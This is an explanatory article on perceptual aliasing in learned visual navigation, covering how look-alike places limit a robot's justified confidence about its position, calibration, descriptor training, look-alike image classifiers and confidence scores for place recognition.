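# Perceptual aliasing in learned visual navigation, and what it means for an agent's confidence about its own position

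## What perceptual aliasing is and how it limits what an agent can know

Perceptual aliasing occurs when an agent's observations from two different places are identical or too similar for it to tell apart. The agent may be a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that moves through a simulated house. A hotel guest who steps out of the lift on the wrong floor has the same problem, because the carpet, doors and lamps match those on the right floor and only the room numbers differ. Flights of stairs in a tall building also look alike, as do supermarket aisles to a camera whose resolution is too low to make the labels legible.

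Localisation is working out where an agent is, either on a map or relative to places it has seen before. The map may be a floor plan with coordinates, a collection of photographs with known locations, or a graph whose nodes are places and whose links are passable routes. The agent's pose is its position and the direction it faces. *Mobile Robot Localization*, a textbook chapter by Siegwart and Nourbakhsh, writes a wheeled robot's pose as (x, y, θ), where x and y give its position on the floor and θ gives its heading. An observation is the sensor data from one moment, here usually a single camera image.

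### Many places, one observation

An agent at pose x receives the observation h(x). If every place had its own observation, the agent could in principle invert h to determine its place from the image. Under aliasing, h(x₁) = h(x₂) for poses x₁ and x₂ in two different places. The mapping from places to observations is then many-to-one, so it has no inverse.

Siegwart and Nourbakhsh regard perceptual aliasing as normal for robots but rare for people, whose eyes nearly always pick up something unique. People experience it in places like a pitch-dark building or a maze of tall hedges. They also distinguish aliasing from sensor noise, which makes readings from the same place vary and can be reduced by combining several readings. Aliasing occurs when different places produce the same reading, so a perfect sensor would not remove it. Even without noise, they write, a single reading is generally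 not enough to determine a robot's position. Taking more photographs from the same spot in an ambiguous corridor does not help, however sharp they are.

*Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) gives both a strict and a loose definition of perceptual aliasing, because two camera images almost never match pixel for pixel. Exact aliasing occurs when a view of one scene and a view of another produce the same observation. Probabilistic aliasing requires only that the observation's probabilities from the two viewpoints differ by less than a small threshold.

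Whether two places alias depends on the sensor as well as the building. A range scanner returns the same distances all along a flat wall, but a colour camera might pick up a poster on it. *Perceptual ambiguity maps for robot localizability with range perception* (Ruiz-Mayor, Crespo and Trivino, 2017) treats ambiguity as a property of the sensor and the static environment together. It distinguishes ambiguity from uncertainty about position, which ambiguity can cause. A robot that has just left a known lift may be in a highly ambiguous corridor and still have good grounds for knowing which corridor it is in.

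*TOPO-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robots that map places as a graph, lists uniform office corridors, near-identical street crossings and repetitive natural trails as examples of perceptual aliasing for cameras. The study tested 11 visual place recognition methods, which find the stored image most like the current one, on 200 pairs of images. The methods' similarity scores had a mean correlation of 0.83 with one another, which suggests that most of the ambiguity comes from the places themselves. Some of it must still depend on the network, and networks trained on similar data may confuse the same places.

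The term came from research on agents that learn by trial and error. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, used it for any overlap between states of the world and an agent's internal states. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, narrowed it to indistinguishable situations that call for different responses. The example is a robot that sees only forwards, where whether it should reverse depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. By that definition, two identical corridors do not count as aliased for a robot that would do the same thing in both, but they are still a problem if the robot has to report which floor it is on.

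In *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018) count aliasing among the main causes of failure in systems that build a map while locating themselves in it, and point out that the false matches agree with one another. If corridor B has the same arrangement of doors as corridor A, a robot in B that matches the first door to A's first door will match the second to A's second, and each match will seem to confirm the last. A check that only counts agreeing matches then wrongly suggests that the robot is in A. In *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026), a pipeline that matched each image of an indoor recording separately kept losing the correct region of the map. Such a pipeline can return plausible-looking poses in the wrong region. The test covers one selected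 episode, so it gives no general failure rate.

### What a single image can establish

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, sets a ceiling on what an agent can learn from an image. For two candidate places A and B and an image z, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(A\mid z)}{P(B\mid z)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(z\mid A)}{P(z\mid B)}$$

The left side gives the odds after the agent sees the image. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which reflect what the agent had reason to believe beforehand. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the image is in A than in B. The image can affect the odds only through this ratio.

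Suppose a robot is switched on in one of two identical corridors and has no reason to favour either, so the prior odds are 1. Its camera shows a beige wall, a fire door and an extinguisher, a view that appears in 2% of pictures from corridor A and 2% of pictures from corridor B. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.02 = 1, so the odds after the image are 1 × 1 = 1, or 50:50. The robot may have learned that it is in a corridor rather than the lobby, and roughly how far it is from the fire door, but it has learned nothing about which corridor it is in. That image alone cannot justify more than 50% confidence in either corridor. A larger network does not raise this limit, which falls to 25% if the robot is equally likely to be on any of four identical floors.

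A detail that differs between the corridors would help. If a scuff mark shows in 80% of such pictures from A and 20% from B, the likelihood ratio is 4, and seeing the mark raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%. Earlier views and movements can also help by giving the agent better prior odds.

The formula also shows a weakness in the loose definition of aliasing, which subtracts one probability from the other. An image with probability 0.001 in A and 0.00001 in B counts as aliased under almost any threshold because the difference is so small, even though the ratio of 100 to 1 makes the image strong evidence for A.

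### Ambiguous views and unfamiliar views

An agent can also lack a basis for judging its position because the view resembles nothing in its training data, as when a robot trained in offices enters a greenhouse. This differs from aliasing, in which the view closely matches two or more known places.

Detecting ambiguous inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones take different measurements, as Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues showed in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). They trained networks on handwritten digits, including some deliberately ambiguous ones, then tested them on pictures of clothing. They measured the entropy of the softmax output. The softmax is the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and entropy measures how evenly those numbers are spread over the possible answers. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, but for an unfamiliar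 picture it could be low, high or in between, depending on which of several networks trained on the same data produced it. They also measured density, which is how closely the network's internal features for a picture resemble those for the training pictures. In a network with suitable constraints on its features, density separated clothing from digits but not ambiguous digits from clear ones. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about the softmax layer, which can learn intermediate probabilities where classes overlap but does not become less confident far from the training data.

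An alarm for unfamiliar views would not go off in either of the two corridors, because the robot's training data contain plenty of beige walls and fire doors.

A new place can also look familiar. In 51 tests in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a robot returns to a mapped place that looks much like another place on the map. In another 194, it stands somewhere new that resembles a mapped place and should decline to match. The best baseline on the ambiguous returns got 23.5% of them right, but at the same threshold it correctly declined in only 16.5% of the new places. A stricter threshold raised correct refusals to 57.7% but cut accuracy on ambiguous returns to 2.0%. *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* (2026) reports an improvement on ambiguous returns in the same benchmark, though accuracy there remains low for every method.

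Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about unfamiliar views is fairly clearly epistemic, but aliasing has been classified as both. *KappaPlace* (2026), on place recognition, groups methods that model visual ambiguity as aleatoric, while *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), on agents that follow instructions in ordinary language, links confusion between similar landmarks to epistemic uncertainty.

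An agent's uncertainty about its position can be called reducible or irreducible, depending on what the agent may do next. If it must answer from one image, it cannot reduce the uncertainty, but if it may turn its camera, it can do so by looking at a room number. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the split depends on the chosen model, since a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue similarly that, for agents built on language models, ambiguity in a user's question looks irreducible until the agent can ask a follow-up. They also show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict when a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two that contradict each other. The uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how many possibilities remain. A robot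 that has narrowed its location from 200 rooms to two look-alikes is in much the same state.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the point a proof. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The data that ordinary collection yields are coin flips unrelated to J, while an observation from elsewhere reveals J exactly. Any number of coin flips leaves the uncertainty about J at one bit, and a single observation from elsewhere removes it. Let J stand for "which corridor", the coin flips for images of the plain stretch of wall and the other observation for a room number, and the construction becomes the two-corridor problem. Young also bounds the noisy case. If each look at the informative spot misleads with probability ε, the remaining uncertainty due to J after k independent looks is at most

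$$\left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^{k}$$

in nats, a unit in which one bit is about 0.69. For a door sign that the robot misreads one time in ten, the term in brackets is 0.6, and five looks bring the bound down to about 0.08. The looks have to be independent, which five frames of the same blurred sign are not.

### Calibration and its blind spot

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all the answers an agent gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, sets out the usual formal version. With ŷ for the answer the model ranks first, p̂ for the probability it assigns to that answer and Y for the truth, the model is calibrated if

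$$P(Y=\hat{y}\mid \hat{p}=c)=c\quad\text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The common measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

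Suppose a robot makes 100 estimates of its position. It makes 60 with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right. It makes the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Pavlovic notes, among other faults, that the measure changes with the number of bins and uses only the top probability. An agent split 50:50 between two look-alike corridors therefore counts the same as one that puts 50% on a corridor and spreads the rest over fifty rooms. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration had worsened in modern networks even as their classification errors fell. Plain miscalibration is often easy to correct, though, and the paper found that the most effective remedy was often temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant.

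When there is aliasing, such a remedy may have nothing to fix. Suppose an agent was in corridor A nine times in ten during training, and the other times in the identical corridor B. It learns to answer "A, 90%" in both. Over 1,000 visits in the same proportions, it is right 900 times, so its accuracy matches its confidence and its ECE is zero. Yet it is wrong every time it is in B. The 90% follows from Bayes' rule, since prior odds of nine to one for A, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 1, are still nine to one. All of that confidence comes from the prior, so the agent could have given the same report without seeing the image. If it later visited both corridors equally often, its accuracy would drop to 50% while it went on reporting 90%, for an ECE of 0.40. No adjustment based on the image alone can make the agent less confident when it is in B than when it is in A, because the image is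 the same.

This happens because calibration is an average over groups. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of patients to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer. Everyone in one subgroup might have the disease, but only 20% of those in another. The paper splits a model's expected error into a calibration loss, a grouping loss for cases that share a score but have different true probabilities given the input, and an irreducible loss that no model could avoid with that input. The "A, 90%" agent has a Brier score (a measure of squared error) of 0.18. If the images are identical, all of that is irreducible. If each image has a legible room number in the corner and the network ignores it, all of it is grouping loss, which a better network could remove. The Brier score and the ECE are the same in both cases, so neither shows whether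 the ambiguity lies in the building or in the network. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) likewise notes that a model can ignore part of its input and still be well calibrated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training set.

### Estimate, internal confidence and stated confidence

A report such as "corridor A, 90% sure" involves three things that may not match. The position estimate is the answer itself, such as a pose, a room or a node on a graph. The internal confidence is what the system computes about that answer. It may be a belief, which is a probability distribution over the places where the agent might be, or a confidence score, which ranks estimates by how far to trust them and need not be a probability. For example, a similarity of 0.83 between two images does not mean an 83% chance that they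 show the same place. The stated confidence is what the agent reports to a user or another program.

If the robot's belief is correctly split almost equally between the two corridors, but the software reports only the slightly more likely one, the user receives a definite answer with no sign of the uncertainty. In another robot, the image matcher may give the wrong corridor a high score, and the robot will pass that error on unchanged. If a language model writes the report, what it writes may not be based on any number from the localisation software.

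Words can also convey more than a percentage. Kirchhof and colleagues want language-model agents to explain why they are uncertain, which options remain and what further information would help. "I am equally likely to be in corridor A or corridor B, and the next door number would show which" tells a user about the other candidate and what to check next, both of which "Corridor A, 50%" leaves out.

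## How learned visual features create or remove look-alike places

Most visual localisation systems compare images by their descriptors, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from them. A descriptor may hold less information than its image, so the network can give views of two corridors almost the same descriptor even when the camera has captured their different door numbers.

### From image to descriptor

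The network in *MegaLoc* (Berton and Masone, 2025) has a typical recent design. It shrinks a photo to 322 × 322 pixels and passes it to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. DINOv2 divides the image into 23 × 23 patches and computes a list of numbers describing each patch and its surroundings. A second stage, called SALAD, distributes the patches over 64 clusters and pools the contents of each cluster into 256 numbers. It adds another 256 for the whole image, for a total of 16,640 numbers. A final layer reduces these to 8,448 and scales the resulting vector to length 1.

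A visual place recognition system computes descriptors for all its stored images in advance, then finds the stored descriptor y closest to the descriptor x of the current view. Because both descriptors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so the closest descriptor is also the one with the highest cosine similarity.

Detail can disappear at several of these steps. A door number that is legible in the original photo may be unreadable at 322 pixels. Pooling then dilutes the detail that remains. If a descriptor were a plain average of the 529 patches, a sign that filled one patch would contribute about 0.2% of it.

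### How training sets the distances

Training determines which images end up close together. The classic method is the triplet loss, which NetVLAD, an early learned descriptor, used to align images of the same place under different conditions. For a network f, it is

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert+m\bigr)$$

Here a is an image of a place, p is another image of the same place, n is an image of a different place, and m is a margin. Suppose m is 0.1, and a is 0.5 from p but 0.4 from n. The loss is 0.2, and training adjusts the network to bring a and p together and push n away. Once n is at least 0.1 farther from a than p is, the loss is zero and that triplet no longer changes the network.

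If the anchor image a shows a corridor and the negative image n shows a café, the network can bring the triplet loss to zero using colour and layout alone, without encoding the door number. A second corridor with similar walls would make a more useful n, because the network would have to encode finer details to tell the two apart. But if the images of the two corridors are identical, their embeddings f(a) and f(n) are equal, and no amount of training can bring the loss below the margin m.

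Many recent methods use the multi-similarity loss instead, as Kim, Jung and Kim note in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026). This loss compares many pairs of images in a batch and gives more weight to the difficult ones. Berton and Masone apply it to groups of 128 images, four from each of 32 places. Other methods, including CosPlace and EigenPlaces, treat each place as a class and train the network to assign images to the right one. The network's descriptors for images of one class then tend to cluster.

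All these losses depend on what counts as one place. Place recognition researchers usually treat images taken within 25 metres of each other as the same place. That works on a street, but in an office block it can group a corridor with the one directly above it. For their indoor training data, Berton and Masone instead require images of one place to show overlapping views.

### Invariance and distinctiveness

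Training images of one place may differ in season, light, viewpoint and passing traffic, and a network lowers its loss by ignoring those differences. It may also learn to ignore posters, stains and small signs, which can change between visits or drop out of view. In a building with repeated corridors, one of these details may be the only visible difference between two places. The training labels do not mark which small details are permanent.

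Izquierdo and Civera (2024) suggest in *Close, But Not There* that current training produces highly invariant descriptors that miss the subtle cues separating nearby views. Their method, CliqueMining, fills half of each training batch with places in one city that look very similar but are at least 25 metres apart. They tested it on Nordland, videos from a train journey in which a method must match summer frames to winter ones to within a single frame. CliqueMining raised a SALAD network's recall@1, the share of queries with a correct first result, from 76.0% to 90.7%. On photos of Pittsburgh, where SALAD already scored 95.1%, it gained only 0.1 points, and another network, MixVPR, lost 2.8 points.

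In Berton and Masone's tests on Baidu, an indoor dataset, CliqueMining barely improved SALAD's recall@1, from 72.7% to 72.9%. CliqueMining draws its difficult examples from street scenes, which probably do little to help a network tell corridors apart.

Too little invariance also creates look-alike places. Kim and colleagues tested 11 methods by matching images taken in one condition, such as daylight, to a database taken in another, such as night. They then added images to the database that showed other places in the same condition as the query. A descriptor that encodes daylight as well as location may match a daytime query to a daytime image of the wrong place. On RobotCar, a driving dataset, AnyLoc's recall@1 fell from 95.9% to 20.2%, even though the added images were all taken more than 100 metres away. Adding night-time images instead had little effect, which suggests that lighting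 caused the drop. MegaLoc's recall@1 fell only from 98.8% to 98.3% in the same test, but it fell from 92.9% to 79.5% on Nordland. Some of the Nordland drop may come from stretches of railway that really do look alike.

Kim and colleagues removed the directions in descriptor space from which a simple classifier could predict the season or time of day. This improved several existing methods, but it also removes any information about place that lies along those directions.

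Viewpoint invariance involves a similar trade-off. Zaffar (2026), in *Exploiting the Test-time Reference Map for Visual Place Recognition*, estimated descriptors for positions between the stored photos to make localisation more precise. The gains were largest with descriptors that change with viewpoint, because viewpoint-invariant ones lack the spatial differences that the method needs.

### Aliasing in the world and aliasing in the features

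Aliasing in the world means two places produce the same image, h(x₁) = h(x₂), or images that differ only in ways unrelated to place, such as sensor noise. No network can reliably distinguish the places using these images. Aliasing in the features means the images contain a useful difference, but the network's descriptors, f(h(x₁)) and f(h(x₂)), are almost the same. A better network can remove this aliasing, but software that receives only the descriptors cannot recover the lost detail.

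In the earlier example, a scuff mark raised the probability that the agent was in corridor A from 50% to 80%. If the descriptor omits the mark and nothing else distinguishes the corridors, the probability stays at 50%.

Zaffar gives white walls as an example of places that are almost indistinguishable in themselves. *SlugTrails* (2026), a benchmark recorded in large campus buildings, describes corridors and stairwells where several distant poses fit the same local observation. In *Region Matters*, by contrast, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) attribute some aliasing to irrelevant regions of the image and train their network to concentrate on the distinctive ones, which can help only if the image has some.

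Giving the two images to a person, or to a stronger method that examines both together, can show which kind of aliasing is present. If either can reliably tell such pairs apart, the distinguishing detail is in the pixels. The test pairs must be new to the method, and the lighting must not reveal which place is which, as it would if every picture of corridor A were taken in the morning and every picture of corridor B in the evening. Failure is weaker evidence that the detail is missing, since a better method might find it.

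In *MVDG*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well SALAD's similarity score could separate pairs of photos showing the same structure from pairs showing different ones, using the threshold that worked best on the test pairs. On one benchmark, where guessing would be right half the time, SALAD reached 62.3% accuracy. Doppelgangers++, a classifier that examines both images together, reached 93.7%, so most of the pairs that SALAD confused must have contained usable differences. Xiao and colleagues' own classifier still failed on some pairs that looked almost identical.

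Local features can create look-alike places even within a single room. Cavallari, Golodetz and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time RGB-D Camera Pose Estimation in Novel Scenes using a Relocalisation Cascade*, used decision trees to link pixels to 3D points in a scene. The trees compare each pixel's depth and colour with those of other pixels in the image. Pixels on two steps of a staircase, or on two doors in a row of matching cupboards, can give the same results. Several camera poses, one step or one cupboard apart, may then fit almost equally well. An earlier version of the system returned a single pose and sometimes chose the wrong one when parts of a scene looked nearly the same. The 2018 version kept the last few candidates and checked each against a 3D model of the scene. This significantly improved results under severe aliasing but took more time.

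### Learning to separate look-alike structures

*Doppelgangers* (Cai, Tung and colleagues, 2023) treats the comparison of similar-looking photos as a separate task, in which a classifier estimates the probability that two photos show the same surface. The training data came from Wikimedia Commons, where contributors often sort photos of a landmark by the side they show. For example, two photos with matching points formed a true pair if both showed the north side, and a look-alike pair, or doppelganger, if one showed the north side and the other the south. The full collection covered 222 landmarks, and the test set had 4,660 pairs from 16 landmarks that the classifier had not seen in training.

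Before classifying a pair, the system searches for matching points and roughly aligns the two photos. The classifier then receives the photos, along with maps showing all the candidate points and maps showing only those with geometrically consistent matches. Areas with many points but few consistent matches suggest a difference. On the Arc de Triomphe, for example, the upper parts of the front and back match well, but the sculptures below do not.

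The classifier reached an average precision of 95.2%, a measure of how well it ranks true pairs above look-alikes. Counting points matched with SIFT, a classic hand-designed method, reached 83.4%, and a classifier trained on whole-image features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached 62.0%. In a smaller training run, Cai and colleagues removed the point maps and left only the photos, and their network's score fell from 93.6% to 64.7%. The photos still contained the differences, but the network did not learn to find them without the maps. One network's failure to tell two places apart is therefore poor evidence that they are indistinguishable.

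In *Doppelgangers++*, Xiangli, Cai and colleagues (2024) extended the work to ordinary streets and buildings. They used GPS positions and compass directions to label image pairs in their VisymScenes dataset, which has 258,000 images from 149 sites. They took features from MASt3R, a network that reconstructs 3D geometry from two photos. MASt3R often merges look-alike surfaces in its own reconstructions, but a classifier trained on its unaltered internal features could tell them apart, so those features contained distinguishing information that was missing from the network's output.

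Doppelgangers++ compared its classifier with the 2023 design, trained on the same data, using 3,000 image pairs from Mapillary, a collection of street photos that neither classifier was trained on. The new classifier had an AUROC of 95.8%, against 70.1% for the 2023 design. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random true pair above a random look-alike pair, so guessing gives 50%.

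Some of the published accuracy figures for VisymScenes rest on faulty labels. In *FlexGlue*, Lindenberger, Sarlin and colleagues (2026) checked the dataset's 3,180 test pairs by hand and found that 418 of the 1,590 pairs labelled as different structures showed the same one. They could not decide on 51 pairs, even with GPS positions. Doppelgangers++ scored 99.0% on the original test set but 88.3% on a cleaned and rebalanced subset.

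LaMAR-DG is the first benchmark of this kind to include indoor scenes. It has 3,000 pairs of images from three sites, with laser scans to establish which views overlap. The difficult look-alike pairs are images that MegaLoc rated as similar but have no overlap. In one such pair, the cameras were on different floors of a building, 0.4 metres apart horizontally and 7.6 metres apart vertically. The usual 25-metre rule would count them as the same place.

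The table gives Lindenberger and colleagues' AUROC results for three classifiers, all trained with the labelled pairs from the 2023 landmark dataset.

| Classifier | Landmarks | Streets (cleaned VisymScenes) | LaMAR-DG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doppelgangers, Cai and colleagues | 94.4% | 66.2% | 69.5% |
| Doppelgangers++, Xiangli and colleagues | 98.1% | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| FlexGlue, Lindenberger and colleagues | 98.4% | 95.9% | 88.8% |

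The two newer classifiers score almost the same on landmarks but differ by ten points on LaMAR-DG. FlexGlue trains one network both to match points and to predict whether two images overlap. Without the point-matching training, its score on LaMAR-DG fell to 79.5%. Adding training pairs from four indoor floors of another dataset raised it to 92.3%. MegaLoc had rated all the look-alike pairs as similar, so these scores show that much of its confusion comes from its features. The remaining errors could be of either kind.

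FlexGlue needs few labelled look-alikes. It scored 88.5% even without any, because training can create them by mirroring one photo of a true pair. Mirroring works for façades with distinctive left and right sides, but a symmetrical corridor looks the same in a mirror, so the network receives the label "different" for a pair with no visible difference. Xiao and colleagues found that mirroring made nearly indistinguishable pairs especially difficult for their method.

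### The strongest descriptors in repetitive buildings

In 2025, MegaLoc reached a recall@1 of 87.7% on the indoor Baidu dataset, compared with 72.7% for SALAD and 69.0% for NetVLAD, two earlier descriptors. Berton and Masone also used it as the first stage of a full localisation system on LaMAR, the dataset behind LaMAR-DG. At CAB, a building with several similar floors, the system placed 60.4% of phone images within 1 metre and 5 degrees of their true pose, compared with 54.0% when it used NetVLAD, which dates from 2016. On one set of San Francisco street photos, recall@1 rose from 40.1% with NetVLAD to 95.3% with MegaLoc. The CAB result also depends on the later stages of the system, so aliasing may not fully explain why the gain there was smaller.

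Berton and Masone call image retrieval for localisation almost solved, and expect that re-ranking its results with an image matcher could correct many of the remaining errors. Comparing images in pairs takes longer than comparing stored descriptors, so a robot would normally do it only for a shortlist. Checking 20 candidates would take about 0.6 seconds with FlexGlue and 2.5 seconds with Doppelgangers++, at the speeds Lindenberger and colleagues report. *XDG* (2026) adapts an existing 3D vision network to the same task and achieves competitive accuracy while running more than three times as fast as earlier classifiers.

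Re-ranking cannot help if the descriptor leaves the correct place off the shortlist. If the shortlist includes photos from two identical corridors, a good matcher should give both high scores, so the ambiguity remains.

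## Confidence in an image match

A place recognition system always returns the closest stored photo, even if the robot is somewhere not on the map. A confidence score helps the system decide whether to use the match. The score can come from the similarities of the retrieved photos, from the robot's current view (the query), from a detailed comparison of two images, or from the locations of the retrieved photos. Some scores measure confidence and others measure uncertainty, so a high value can indicate either a reliable or an unreliable match.

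Researchers usually judge a confidence score by its AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. They sort the matches from highest to lowest confidence and accept them one at a time. At each step, precision is the share of accepted matches that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct matches accepted so far. The area is 1 if every correct match comes before every wrong one.

When most matches are correct, a confidence score can reach a high AUC-PR while detecting hardly any of the wrong ones, as Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Déjà Vu*. Sferrazza, Berton and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *To Match or Not to Match* with MegaLoc, whose first result was correct for 85.5% of queries on average across ten datasets. Random numbers used as confidence scores had an average AUC-PR of 0.85.

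### Distances and similarity scores

The simplest confidence score is the distance between the query's descriptor and the closest stored one. Zaffar, Nan and Kooij (2024), in *On the Estimation of Image-matching Uncertainty in Visual Place Recognition*, compared it with more elaborate scores on six datasets. In one of their examples, a photo that is mostly sky has a descriptor close to that of a photo of a different place, so the score makes a wrong match look reliable.

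Zaffar and colleagues compare the best match with the second best by dividing the smallest distance by the second smallest. A ratio near 1 means that another photo fits almost as well, but that photo may be another view of the same place. In *Unsupervised Complementary-aware Multi-process Fusion for Visual Place Recognition*, Hausler, Fischer and Milford (2021) avoid this problem by ignoring photos within a set window around the best match in the database, then dividing the best similarity by the highest among the remaining photos. They used this ratio to choose which of ten place recognition techniques to combine for each image. Their mean recall@1 on 12 datasets was 79%, compared with 74% when they combined all ten techniques, but on images from an indoor corridor it was two points lower than with all ten.

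Miller, Milford and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Lens of Doubt*, use the top k similarities instead of the top two. With s₁ as the highest similarity and sᵢ as the i-th highest, their Ratio Spread (RS) and Similarity Distribution (SD) are

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=2}^{k}\frac{s_i}{s_1},\qquad \mathrm{SD}=\frac{s_{\text{median}}}{s_1}$$

Their combined score, Statistical Uncertainty (SU), is a weighted average:

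$$\mathrm{SU}=\alpha\,\mathrm{RS}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{SD}$$

They set k to 10 and α to 0.5. High values mean high uncertainty.

Suppose the five best photos have similarities of 0.92, 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Then

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{0.55+0.52+0.50+0.48}{4\times 0.92}=0.56,\qquad \mathrm{SD}=\frac{0.52}{0.92}=0.57$$

If the similarities are 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55 instead,

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{0.91+0.90+0.60+0.55}{4\times 0.92}=0.80,\qquad \mathrm{SD}=\frac{0.90}{0.92}=0.98$$

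The table adds the two older scores, with distances computed from the similarities for descriptors of length 1.

| Retrieved photos | Smallest distance | Smallest ÷ second smallest | RS | SD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One strong match | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Three strong matches | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The smallest distance is the same in both cases, but the close rivals affect the other scores. Three strong matches may show three look-alike corridors, which gives the robot good reason to be unsure, or one corridor from three positions a metre apart, which gives it very little. RS is 0.80 and SD is 0.98 either way, so only the locations of the photos can distinguish the two situations. The window used by Hausler and colleagues partly does this, because neighbouring photos in a recorded route usually show neighbouring places. The ratio is 1.53 if the three photos are neighbours,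 since the closest rival outside the window then has a similarity of 0.60, and 1.01 if they show separate corridors.

The number of candidates matters too. If three of ten photos have similarities of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 and the other seven have 0.55, the median is 0.55 and SD is 0.60, the same as if only the best photo stood out. SD therefore misses up to four look-alikes among ten candidates. RS rises, but only from 0.60 to 0.68.

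Miller and colleagues tested these scores with nine place recognition methods on six datasets. SU had a mean AUC-PR of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for RS and SD, 0.88 for the ratio of the two best matches and 0.83 for plain distance. SU took under 0.03 milliseconds per query. The nine methods had a mean recall@1 of 0.84, so random confidence scores should also have an AUC-PR of about 0.84. Plain distance was therefore no better than chance, and SU was halfway between chance and a perfect ordering. Sferrazza and colleagues got better results with distance, which scored 0.93 with MegaLoc. They suggest that distances are more informative in a more robust network.

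The scores are most useful when the season or light has changed. In the journal version of the paper, Miller, Milford and colleagues (2026) matched winter views from the Nordland railway to autumn photos. Recall@1 was only 62%, but RS, SD and SU all had an AUC-PR of 0.91. They also say that the scores stop working in a long tunnel or along a symmetrical façade, where all the candidates look nearly the same, so their similarities give little indication of whether the best one is correct.

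### Learned uncertainty

A network can also learn to estimate uncertainty from the image itself. *Bayesian Triplet Loss* (Warburg, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single-point descriptor with a probability distribution, whose width is used as the image's uncertainty. The ordinary triplet loss compares an image's distance to a photo of the same place with its distance to a photo of a different place. The Bayesian version uses the probability that the photo of the same place is closer.

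*STUN* (Cai, Lu and Huang, 2022) trains two networks. A teacher learns descriptors in the usual way, and a student learns to reproduce them while predicting a variance for each image. The loss divides the student's error by the predicted variance, which reduces the penalty on difficult images. Another term penalises large variances so that the student doesn't predict a large variance for every image. On street photos of Pittsburgh, the student's recall@1 was 61.3%, compared with 54.8% for a standard triplet network.

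*KappaPlace*, from 2026, describes each image with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. For a descriptor z of length 1, its density is

$$p(z;\mu,\kappa)=C_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu^{\top}z}$$

Here μ is the direction at the centre of the distribution, κ is its concentration, and C is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A high κ concentrates the probability around μ, and a κ of zero spreads it evenly over the sphere. During training, μ is the prototype of the image's true place, a typical descriptor that the network has learned for that place. A high κ increases the training loss when the image's descriptor lies far from the prototype, so the network learns to predict a low κ for such images. Adding the module to a trained network does not change the network's matches.

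For a query Q and a stored photo R, the uncertainty of the match is

$$U=\frac{1}{\lVert \kappa_Q z_Q+\kappa_R z_R\rVert}$$

The denominator is the length of the sum of two vectors, one for each image, with lengths κ_Q and κ_R. It is large when both concentrations are high and the images' descriptors point the same way. The formula therefore distinguishes two clear images that agree from two vague ones that happen to agree.

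However, it does not weigh candidate places against each other. Suppose every image has a κ of 100, and photos of corridors A and B have similarities of 0.92 and 0.91 to the query. The denominator is 196 for A and 195 for B, so both matches look equally reliable, even though the robot cannot be in both corridors.

A more general difficulty is that these networks learn which images are ambiguous from their training data, while aliasing depends on the map in use. Zaffar and colleagues give the example of sky, which fits many places on an outdoor map but would identify the location in a building with a single open-air patio. In another of their examples, STUN gave high uncertainty to a patterned wall, which is often ambiguous, but the match was correct because only one wall on that map had the pattern. Across their six datasets, Bayesian Triplet Loss had a mean AUC-PR of 0.28 and STUN 0.54,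 both below the 0.69 of plain distance.

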